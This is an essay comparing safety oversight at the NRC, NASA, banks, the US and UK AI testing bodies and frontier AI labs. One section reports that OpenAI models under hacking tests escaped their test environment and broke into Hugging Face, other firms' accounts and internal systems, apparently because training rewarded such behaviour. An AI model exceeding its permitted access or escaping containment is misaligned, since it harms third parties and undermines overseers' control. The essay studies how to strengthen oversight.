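A new agency needs experts on its first day, and nearly all of them work for the old agency or the industry. They bring their habits and friendships with them. A regulator that no longer has to promote an industry can also still depend on it for money. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. These fees threaten its independence less than an auditor's fees do, because reactor owners can't switch to a more lenient regulator, but an industry in decline pays for a smaller NRC.

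A legislature can also make promotion part of a safety regulator's job again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to facilitate the use of civilian nuclear technology while continuing to protect the public, as Geiger notes. The NRC again has to serve both aims, though another department is still in charge of promotion.

### Independence from politicians

A regulator separate from the promoting department may still answer to a president who wants the industry to grow. Congress therefore gave NRC commissioners staggered five-year terms, allowed no more than three of the five to come from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A commissioner could then vote against a reactor the president wanted without being fired for it.

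The objection is that nobody elected the commissioners. How much risk to accept in exchange for electricity is partly a political question, and voters who dislike the answer need someone to hold responsible. The Supreme Court took a similar view in June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's executive power must answer to the president, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protection was now in doubt, the National Law Review reports.

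Stein also complains that after Congress ordered reforms in 2019, NRC commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, though their own procedures allow 18 to 60. They finished only a fifth of the votes on time, and no president tried to remove anyone for it. Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent, because presidents have always chosen its commissioners and approved its budget. Even the Kemeny commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power.

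Elected politicians have a good claim to set the rules, such as how safe a reactor must be, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular reactor meets them. That is a question of fact, and politicians have a political interest in the answer. Independence is most valuable for findings of this kind, and a regulator can be accountable for them in other ways, such as publishing its reasons and defending them in court.

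### The NRC since 2025

President Trump has brought the NRC's rules and its people under closer control. In February 2025, an executive order required independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House before publishing them. If the NRC and the White House disagree, the president decides, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). A second order, in May 2025, told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The new rules were to set fixed licensing deadlines, including an 18-month limit for applications to build and operate reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

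In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No president had dismissed one of its commissioners before. The agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff that year, including many of its senior technical experts.

The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, has also regained influence over the regulator. One of its legal advisers sits with senior NRC officials on a steering committee for the reforms, according to Camacho. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told senators that this adviser had predicted at a meeting that the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the energy and defence departments had already approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said the adviser had only proposed that the agencies review safety at the same time. Guidance issued in January 2026 lets NRC staff observe the departments'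 work early but leaves commercial licensing to the NRC.

In the same month the energy secretary dropped his department's rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", partly to advance talks with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's own standards. By July the NRC had proposed dropping the principle too, and said this would still give reasonable assurance of adequate protection (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*).

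The administration says the old NRC was the obstacle to new reactors. The White House's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counts 133 completed reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, and only a fraction of that number since. Safety advocates blame cheap natural gas, lack of financing and other causes outside the NRC's control, according to Camacho. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the overhaul as an experiment that will test whether overregulation really held the industry back. The order's comparison cannot show whether regulation caused the decline, because demand for reactors also changed after 1978.

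Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chair of the NRC in January 2026, agrees with the administration about faster licensing but denies that safety has suffered. "Independence does not mean isolation," he told an energy conference (Acharya, 2026). He spent more than 20 years in various NRC roles and also worked as an executive at a nuclear power company. In March 2026 the commission finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors 21 months ahead of its legal deadline. But political control has not always saved time. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, and it was still under White House review in February 2026.

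Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes on their instructions. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents have become more likely because the agency is overstretched and less able to resist pressure for quick approvals. It suggests that courts, insurers and Congress could make up for some of this lost independence. But courts usually act after a licence has been granted, and generalist judges are poorly placed to review engineering judgements.

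The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still has some internal protection for its independence. Its technical staff write their own safety evaluations, and a standing committee of outside experts reviews reactor applications in public. Steve Burns, a former chair, thinks the test will be how the NRC treats designs that the energy department or the military has already approved. If it sends one back, that would show that its separate judgement still has some effect.

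### America's AI testing centre

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC. Its main testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), checks advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it took its present name in autumn 2026.

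CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Commerce's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre elsewhere because that mission could conflict with safety.

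The centre also depends on the companies it tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, in some cases before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. These agreements are voluntary, and no law requires a company to act on the results. The centre therefore has some reason to avoid offending a company whose next model it wants to test.

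The US centre for AI safety, CAISI, has a regular budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A government loan brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

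CAISI lost two directors within four months in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details about the departure, and the director of NIST took over temporarily.

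In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they did so amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but a weaker reason to withhold a whole report.

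The halt was partial. NIST's list includes later assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, a joint evaluation with Britain and draft guidance on testing, but no new review of an American model. Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, and asked for an explanation by September (Khanna, 2026).

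The reporting line has since moved closer to the president. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science director, Michael Kratsios, and its cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By November two former officials had said that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could change or tone down findings to please the industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because no public document sets out who may alter a report.

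A White House official defended the transfer by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and supporters hope it will bring the centre more prominence and money. There is some evidence that it needs more prominence, since even an independent tester is not much use if nobody consults it. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI had tested one of them only days earlier, but its results had little influence. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers.

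Still, an overseer can have access to the president without giving the president's staff control over its findings. The argument from accountability is also weaker for CAISSI than for the NRC, since the centre cannot license a model or punish a company. In *Slaughter* the Court left open whether the leaders of an agency with no executive power could keep their protection from dismissal. Congress might be able to give that protection to the leaders of a body that only tests and publishes, though the Court has not ruled on such a case.

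### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar conflict, at least formally. The government created it in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI and tries to attract AI companies to Britain. In February 2025 the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. It announced these changes alongside an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services.

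The British institute has nevertheless had more influence than the American centre. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISSI's and its staff at more than three times. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISSI. Like CAISSI, the institute has no regulatory powers, but it works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

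Britain's experience supports the claim that closeness to government can bring a tester money and officials' attention. It also shows that a tester can have both while its findings still reach the public, as the institute's did in the same months that the American centre stopped publicly reviewing American models. But the institute's freedom depends on the goodwill of ministers who also want AI companies to invest. The government set it up without an act of Parliament, so a later minister could narrow its work again or stop its reports without changing the law.

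## Can a safety team inside the company be independent enough?

Neither the American nor the British testing body can order an AI company to stop a test or hold back a model. For now, the people best placed to do so work inside the companies. An internal overseer has access that outsiders lack, but the organisation it checks provides its salary, its information and often its equipment. NASA tried for decades to make its internal safety staff more independent, and investigators examined the results closely after two Space Shuttle crews died.

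### NASA's silent safety programme

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, staff at NASA's Marshall centre and at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, had discussed the launch by telephone, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program", having realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them.

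Many of these staff answered to the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy launch site, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to fly. NASA's chief engineer, who was in charge of safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

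NASA's own records showed the danger, but nobody analysed the trend. The O-rings in this type of joint caused trouble on only one of the first nine Shuttle flights, but on more than half the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Wiley Bunn, the reliability director at Marshall, told the commission that, when properly assembled, the data "jumps off the page". Marshall had also imposed a formal launch constraint on six flights because of O-ring damage, but did not tell the managers above it, although NASA's rules required it to.

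A lack of independence did not cause all of these failures. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson centre, who wanted to streamline the system, proposed a change to the reporting rules that stopped most of Marshall's safety problems from reaching the Shuttle programme's managers. Outsiders also missed the fault. Congress had set up an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but the commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked into the design of the joint.

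The commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, led by a senior official who reported directly to the head of the agency. NASA created the office within months, but gave its chief no direct authority over safety work at the agency's centres, and the programmes kept paying for much of that work. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended that NASA fund the work centrally instead, but it had still not done so when it lost a second Shuttle.

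### Columbia and the power to grant waivers

During *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing seven more astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the safety staff had again been largely silent.

The Shuttle programme bought safety services from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so it could decide how much oversight it wanted. The board objected that programmes in this position "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". One official at Johnson represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess work that was partly their own.

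The safety staff also couldn't carry out detailed analyses themselves, so they could only accept the programme's engineering or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information. Engineers studying the foam strike faced a similar problem. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers refused, and the engineers then had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have had to prove that *Columbia* was safe.

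NASA listed 4,222 Shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. It had waived the normal requirements for 3,233 of them so that they could fly. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The managers who controlled the waivers were also responsible for the budget and the launch schedule.

The board proposed an independent technical authority. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set the technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and check that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

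The power over waivers matters because it changes what happens when the overseer does nothing. A launch goes ahead unless somebody objects if the safety office only gives advice, but an unanswered request stops the launch if the programme needs a waiver from an independent authority. A timid or overworked overseer is therefore less dangerous when it controls waivers, although it may cause long delays.

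### What NASA did with the recommendation

Before it had worked out the details of the technical authority, NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates technical problems anywhere in the agency. The center's director said it had the authority to stop a flight. It received 49 requests in its first six months, at least two from anonymous tipsters, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004).

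The authority began as a network of senior engineers called warrant holders. Each controlled the technical requirements for one system, such as the orbiter, or one engineering discipline. They were funded from a pool at headquarters and did not report to programme managers. This was close to what the board had asked for, but it lasted only about a year. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, where it ran through the directors of the agency's centres. Programme managers remained outside that chain of command, which joined theirs only at the administrator's office.

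Griffin soon had to settle a disagreement between them. In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against launching the Shuttle *Discovery*. They worried that foam on parts of the fuel tank could break off and cause catastrophic damage. Spaceflight Now reported that this would be the first Shuttle flight with a system NASA had formally classified as an "unacceptable risk".

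Griffin approved the launch anyway. The government wanted to finish the International Space Station and retire the Shuttle by 2010, and he argued that this required taking some risks with the programme, according to Spaceflight Now. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the decision because they thought the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* explains that if foam damaged *Discovery*, the astronauts could shelter on the station until a rescue flight arrived. *Discovery*'s safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because the Shuttle had also returned safely from many flights with foam strikes before *Columbia*.

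This was a great improvement on 1986, when nobody had asked the safety staff for their opinion. Two senior officials objected in writing, the public heard about it, and the head of the agency had to give reasons for overruling them. But the Columbia board had wanted an independent body that could halt preparations for a flight, and NASA had not given its overseers that power.

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* presents this system as carrying out the board's recommendation. But NASA has acknowledged that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, in its annual report for 2025, named technical authority as one of the agency's biggest challenges. The panel said that technical authority needs assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting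 support from leaders. It said that staff losses and uncertain budgets put NASA's oversight at risk. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel also blamed fixed-price contracts for weakening NASA's oversight of the companies that build its new spacecraft.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks usually divide internal oversight according to what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the three lines model. The first line is the people who take risks for the bank, such as traders and lenders, and their managers. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which set limits, monitor what the traders and lenders do, and challenge them if necessary. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs properly and reports to the board of directors.

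Risk officers are more exposed than internal auditors because they often answer to a chief executive who also wants the profits that the risks bring in. In 2004 the British bank HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, who later told Parliament he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS rejected his allegations. The bank nearly collapsed in 2008, and a competitor took it over.

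A 2013 study by the finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli is better evidence than a single dismissal. They built an index of how strong the risk function was at large American banking groups. The index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

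During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand were less exposed to extreme losses, had fewer bad loans, and earned better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

Cautious banks may simply be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks. But a new, more cautious chief executive could still have both promoted the risk officer and cut the risks. The index also measures an officer's standing at least as much as independence, since a highly paid executive has a lot to lose by annoying the company.

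In 2012, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied the reporting line more directly and found that, during the crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better returns than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Together, the two studies suggest that risk officers are more effective when they are senior enough to be heard and can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

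### Who can stop an AI release?

The leading AI companies have adopted parts of this structure. Six American companies have also agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams by the end of 2026. The companies' published rules differ on who may stop a release and how much of that power lies outside management.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the first review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group examines whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision.

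That committee gained further protection in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a director of the foundation but only an observer on the company's board. But most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards, which weakened the separation between the two.

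Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. But the officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He had a leading role both in building the models and in judging whether they were safe, much like the official at Johnson who worked for the Shuttle programme and assessed it.

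Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own executives and specialists, including the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, such councils review the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above these councils and also oversees a search engine, an advertising business and much else.

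OpenAI's arrangement gives an outside director the clearest formal power to stop a release, but formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to reinstate him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Part-time directors also depend on managers to tell them about problems that could justify stopping a release.

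Safety teams can be short of computing power as well as money. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control future, more capable systems. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had struggled to get enough. An AI safety team that must ask the product side for computing time is in a similar position to NASA's safety offices, which could do only as much checking as the programmes would pay for.

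Companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Both companies argue that stopping on their own would achieve little while less careful competitors carried on. They may be right, but an internal overseer is still enforcing a standard that the company can lower.

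### The warnings at OpenAI

Most of these rules concern the release of a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's models caused harm before release, during the company's own tests.

Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while running those tests of their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

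During later tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They also broke into accounts at other companies and some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete the tests, and found that its training might have accidentally rewarded similar behaviour.

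*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August. In late May an internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to the models. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

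OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

The employees met both of DeAngelo's conditions by discovering weaknesses in the monitoring and reporting them to the top of the company, but the people who received the report did not act on it. No one can be sure that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. But according to The New York Times, the executives responded to the employees' question about safety by talking about release dates.

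The signs in May and June raise a different problem. The staff who saw them judged, perhaps sincerely, that the test could continue, so no executive had to suppress them. NASA's managers had also become used to foam strikes, because the Shuttle kept coming home, and treated them as a maintenance problem. A team that sees its models break minor rules every week may likewise stop treating this as a warning.

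A veto over releases would not have helped either, because nobody had yet asked to release the model that did most of the damage. An overseer therefore needs the power to stop tests as well as releases.

### An internal auditor for an AI company

Internal audit could help find such gaps before an accident. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how it might work. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve an annual audit plan. The auditors would be separate from the product and safety teams, and their pay would not depend on developing or releasing models.

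Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things that auditors could examine:

- Models: whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model really behaves, and whether its safeguards block harmful answers.
- The systems around the models: whether access controls work, whether monitoring raises useful alerts, and whether staff can contain a problem.
- Governance: whether the right people make decisions about safety, with the right information, and whether the company keeps its own commitments.

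Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Governance changes more slowly and is cheaper to audit, though a company can have good committees but still have bad controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that had documented its risks and incident procedures but was hacked in 2017 through a known weakness that nobody had repaired.

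An audit of systems is the most relevant kind for the OpenAI incident. Auditors would have checked who receives an alert, who may decide to continue and how quickly the models can be cut off. Seven months before the break-in, Gomez and colleagues noted that outside reviewers largely ignored the risks of companies using advanced models internally before release.

The auditors could be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Employees know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the premises, but the public may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs broad access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. They also suggest a cooling-off period for engineers who become auditors, so that nobody audits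 a safeguard they have just helped to design.

A weakness of this proposal is that audits are slow. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but AI developers were releasing major models about every 110 days. Even an urgent review outside the normal plan can take six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits after an incident and automated checks that run continuously. But internal auditors would still only check the safety controls, not operate them. In June they could have told OpenAI's board that the rules for handling alerts were too loose, but someone else would have had to stop the test.

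The proposal is also untested at AI companies. Its support comes from auditing standards and from other industries, including banking, where some banks failed despite having internal auditors.

### A way around the manager

Employees who find a problem may need to report it to someone other than their own manager, such as a board committee or a regulator. A protected channel lets them do so and bars the company from punishing them for it. This weakens the company's control over employees' careers when they have a problem to report. Such protection could have helped Boeing's authorised representatives, many of whom feared the consequences of reporting that they had been pressured.

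AI companies have not always made it easy for employees to speak out. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

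California partly filled this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier AI companies from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who reports a monthly update and share the reports with their directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a manager to ignore or hide a warning.

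The law's protection is narrow, because a danger generally counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who thinks that a test has too little monitoring may not be able to show that the danger is that great.

A reporting channel also helps only if somebody uses it and the recipient acts. NASA had an anonymous reporting system before the *Columbia* accident, but the accident board found that dissenting opinions rarely moved up the hierarchy. The two OpenAI employees wrote to the company's executives, but they needed a recipient who was free to delay the release. Routinely sending such reports to the board's safety committee would be a modest change, and it would at least make it hard for the directors to say later that nobody had told them.

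### Do insiders know better?

Defenders of internal oversight argue that insiders understand the system best, and on technical faults the record largely supports them. NASA's outside advisory panel had a wide range of subjects to cover and missed the fault in the booster joint, while engineers at Marshall and Thiokol knew that hot gas was damaging the O-rings. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone at Hugging Face could have.

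Insiders are more likely to find a technical fault, but their knowledge doesn't stop them from getting used to a danger, and outsiders may notice sooner when this has happened. In 1999 a review team from outside the Shuttle programme warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risks, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. The board that investigated the Columbia accident reached nearly the same conclusions four years later.

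The Columbia board also studied three safety organisations it considered successful. Naval Reactors runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had by then gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE certifies that submarines can keep out water and return to the surface. The Navy created it two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company separate from the Air Force, checks rockets before Air Force launches.

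In the Navy's programmes, managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a safety requirement without approval from the technical authority and, under SUBSAFE, also from the people who verify compliance. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, which is longer than most of the people who might ask for a favour stay in their jobs.

The overseers also have the means to disagree. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it did not have to accept a contractor's analysis. Naval Reactors expects engineers to raise minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for objections themselves.

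Naval Reactors complicates the case for separating designers and overseers entirely, because it is responsible for research, design and construction as well as safety. Its engineers do both jobs, but managers with a budget and a delivery date do not make the technical decisions. Separating technical judgement from the schedule may therefore matter more, which would help explain how oversight from inside an organisation can work.

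The board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, and did not look for others with the same structure that had failed. It reported that 2.9% of the launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. But the figures came from a briefing associated with the corporation, and the two groups of launches did not use the same rockets. The Navy's programmes were also fairly well protected from budget pressure, and their example is harder to follow for an AI company racing its competitors without that protection.

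An AI company could still copy some of this easily. Its board could appoint a technical authority with its own budget and computing power. Staff would need the authority's permission to run a hazardous test with less monitoring than the rules require, or to continue one after a serious alert. At OpenAI on 27 June, the staff on call could decide to let the test continue. Under such a rule, the alert would have stopped the test, and someone with no release date to meet would have had to approve restarting it.

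## When does separation fail to make things safer?

The Navy's reactor programme shows that oversight can succeed inside an organisation. Outside oversight can fail if the overseer gradually adopts the industry's point of view, knows too little about the work, or looks only at documents. Having an outside overseer may also make everyone else less careful.

### Who does the regulator serve?

The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually seek regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. An industry with enough political influence can use the government's power to coerce people to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather keep out new competitors than receive subsidies, because a subsidy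 attracts newcomers who then share it.

When Stigler wrote, American regulators had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler argued that the public tolerates such rules because voters cannot vote on each one separately, and following any of them closely would take more effort than it is worth to a voter.

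If Stigler is right, moving safety decisions to a government agency may achieve little, because the industry will influence the agency too. The agency could do harm by reassuring the public about a dangerous product, or by imposing costs that only large companies can afford.

But most of Stigler's evidence concerns prices and competition. An airline gains from a rule that keeps out competitors, but it may lose heavily from a lax safety rule if its aircraft crash. Even an appreciative essay on ProMarket, a website run by the research centre named after Stigler, says he overclaimed.

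Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too easily. They define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- Explain what the public interest requires, in terms that others could dispute.
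- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry tried to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of the change.

A rule that benefits a company is not proof of capture, because almost any rule benefits someone. An often-cited piece of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to side with the railways more as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was one interested party's prediction and does not show what the commission did.

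Under this test, the gifts that American offshore inspectors accepted from oil companies make capture plausible but do not prove it. Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima comes closer to meeting it, because the parliamentary commission traced delays in the regulator's rules to the power companies' efforts. But the test may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. They accept that they may miss some real capture.

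They also distinguish between degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. A weakly captured safety agency is worth repairing, and many repairs, such as limits on inspectors' future jobs, would make it more independent. Stigler's argument is therefore a good reason to keep checking whether a regulator is still independent, but not to return its decisions to the industry.

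### What a new overseer doesn't know

Defenders of delegation at the FAA argued that nobody outside Boeing knew its aircraft as well as its own engineers. Auditing offers a way to study how much such knowledge matters, because a new auditor usually knows a company less well than one who has checked its books for years.

Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client. They found no evidence that it was more likely in long relationships. They concluded that forcing companies to change audit firms could make audits worse.

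Fraud may be more common under new auditors for reasons other than inexperience. A company planning to falsify its accounts may first look for a new auditor, and young, fast-growing companies may be both more prone to fraud and more likely to have a new auditor. Researchers who later used a larger database of frauds also found more fraud in the first three years of an auditor's tenure, but they found no relation between tenure and fraud when they used the full range of tenure instead of a three-year cutoff.

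The opposite worry is that an auditor becomes too friendly with a client. Smith, in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, mentions the electronics retailer Crazy Eddie and two other companies whose frauds lasted several years. These cases seem to support the worry, but Smith warns that they can mislead, because how long an auditor expects to stay also affects how hard the auditor works and whether the client attempts fraud at all.

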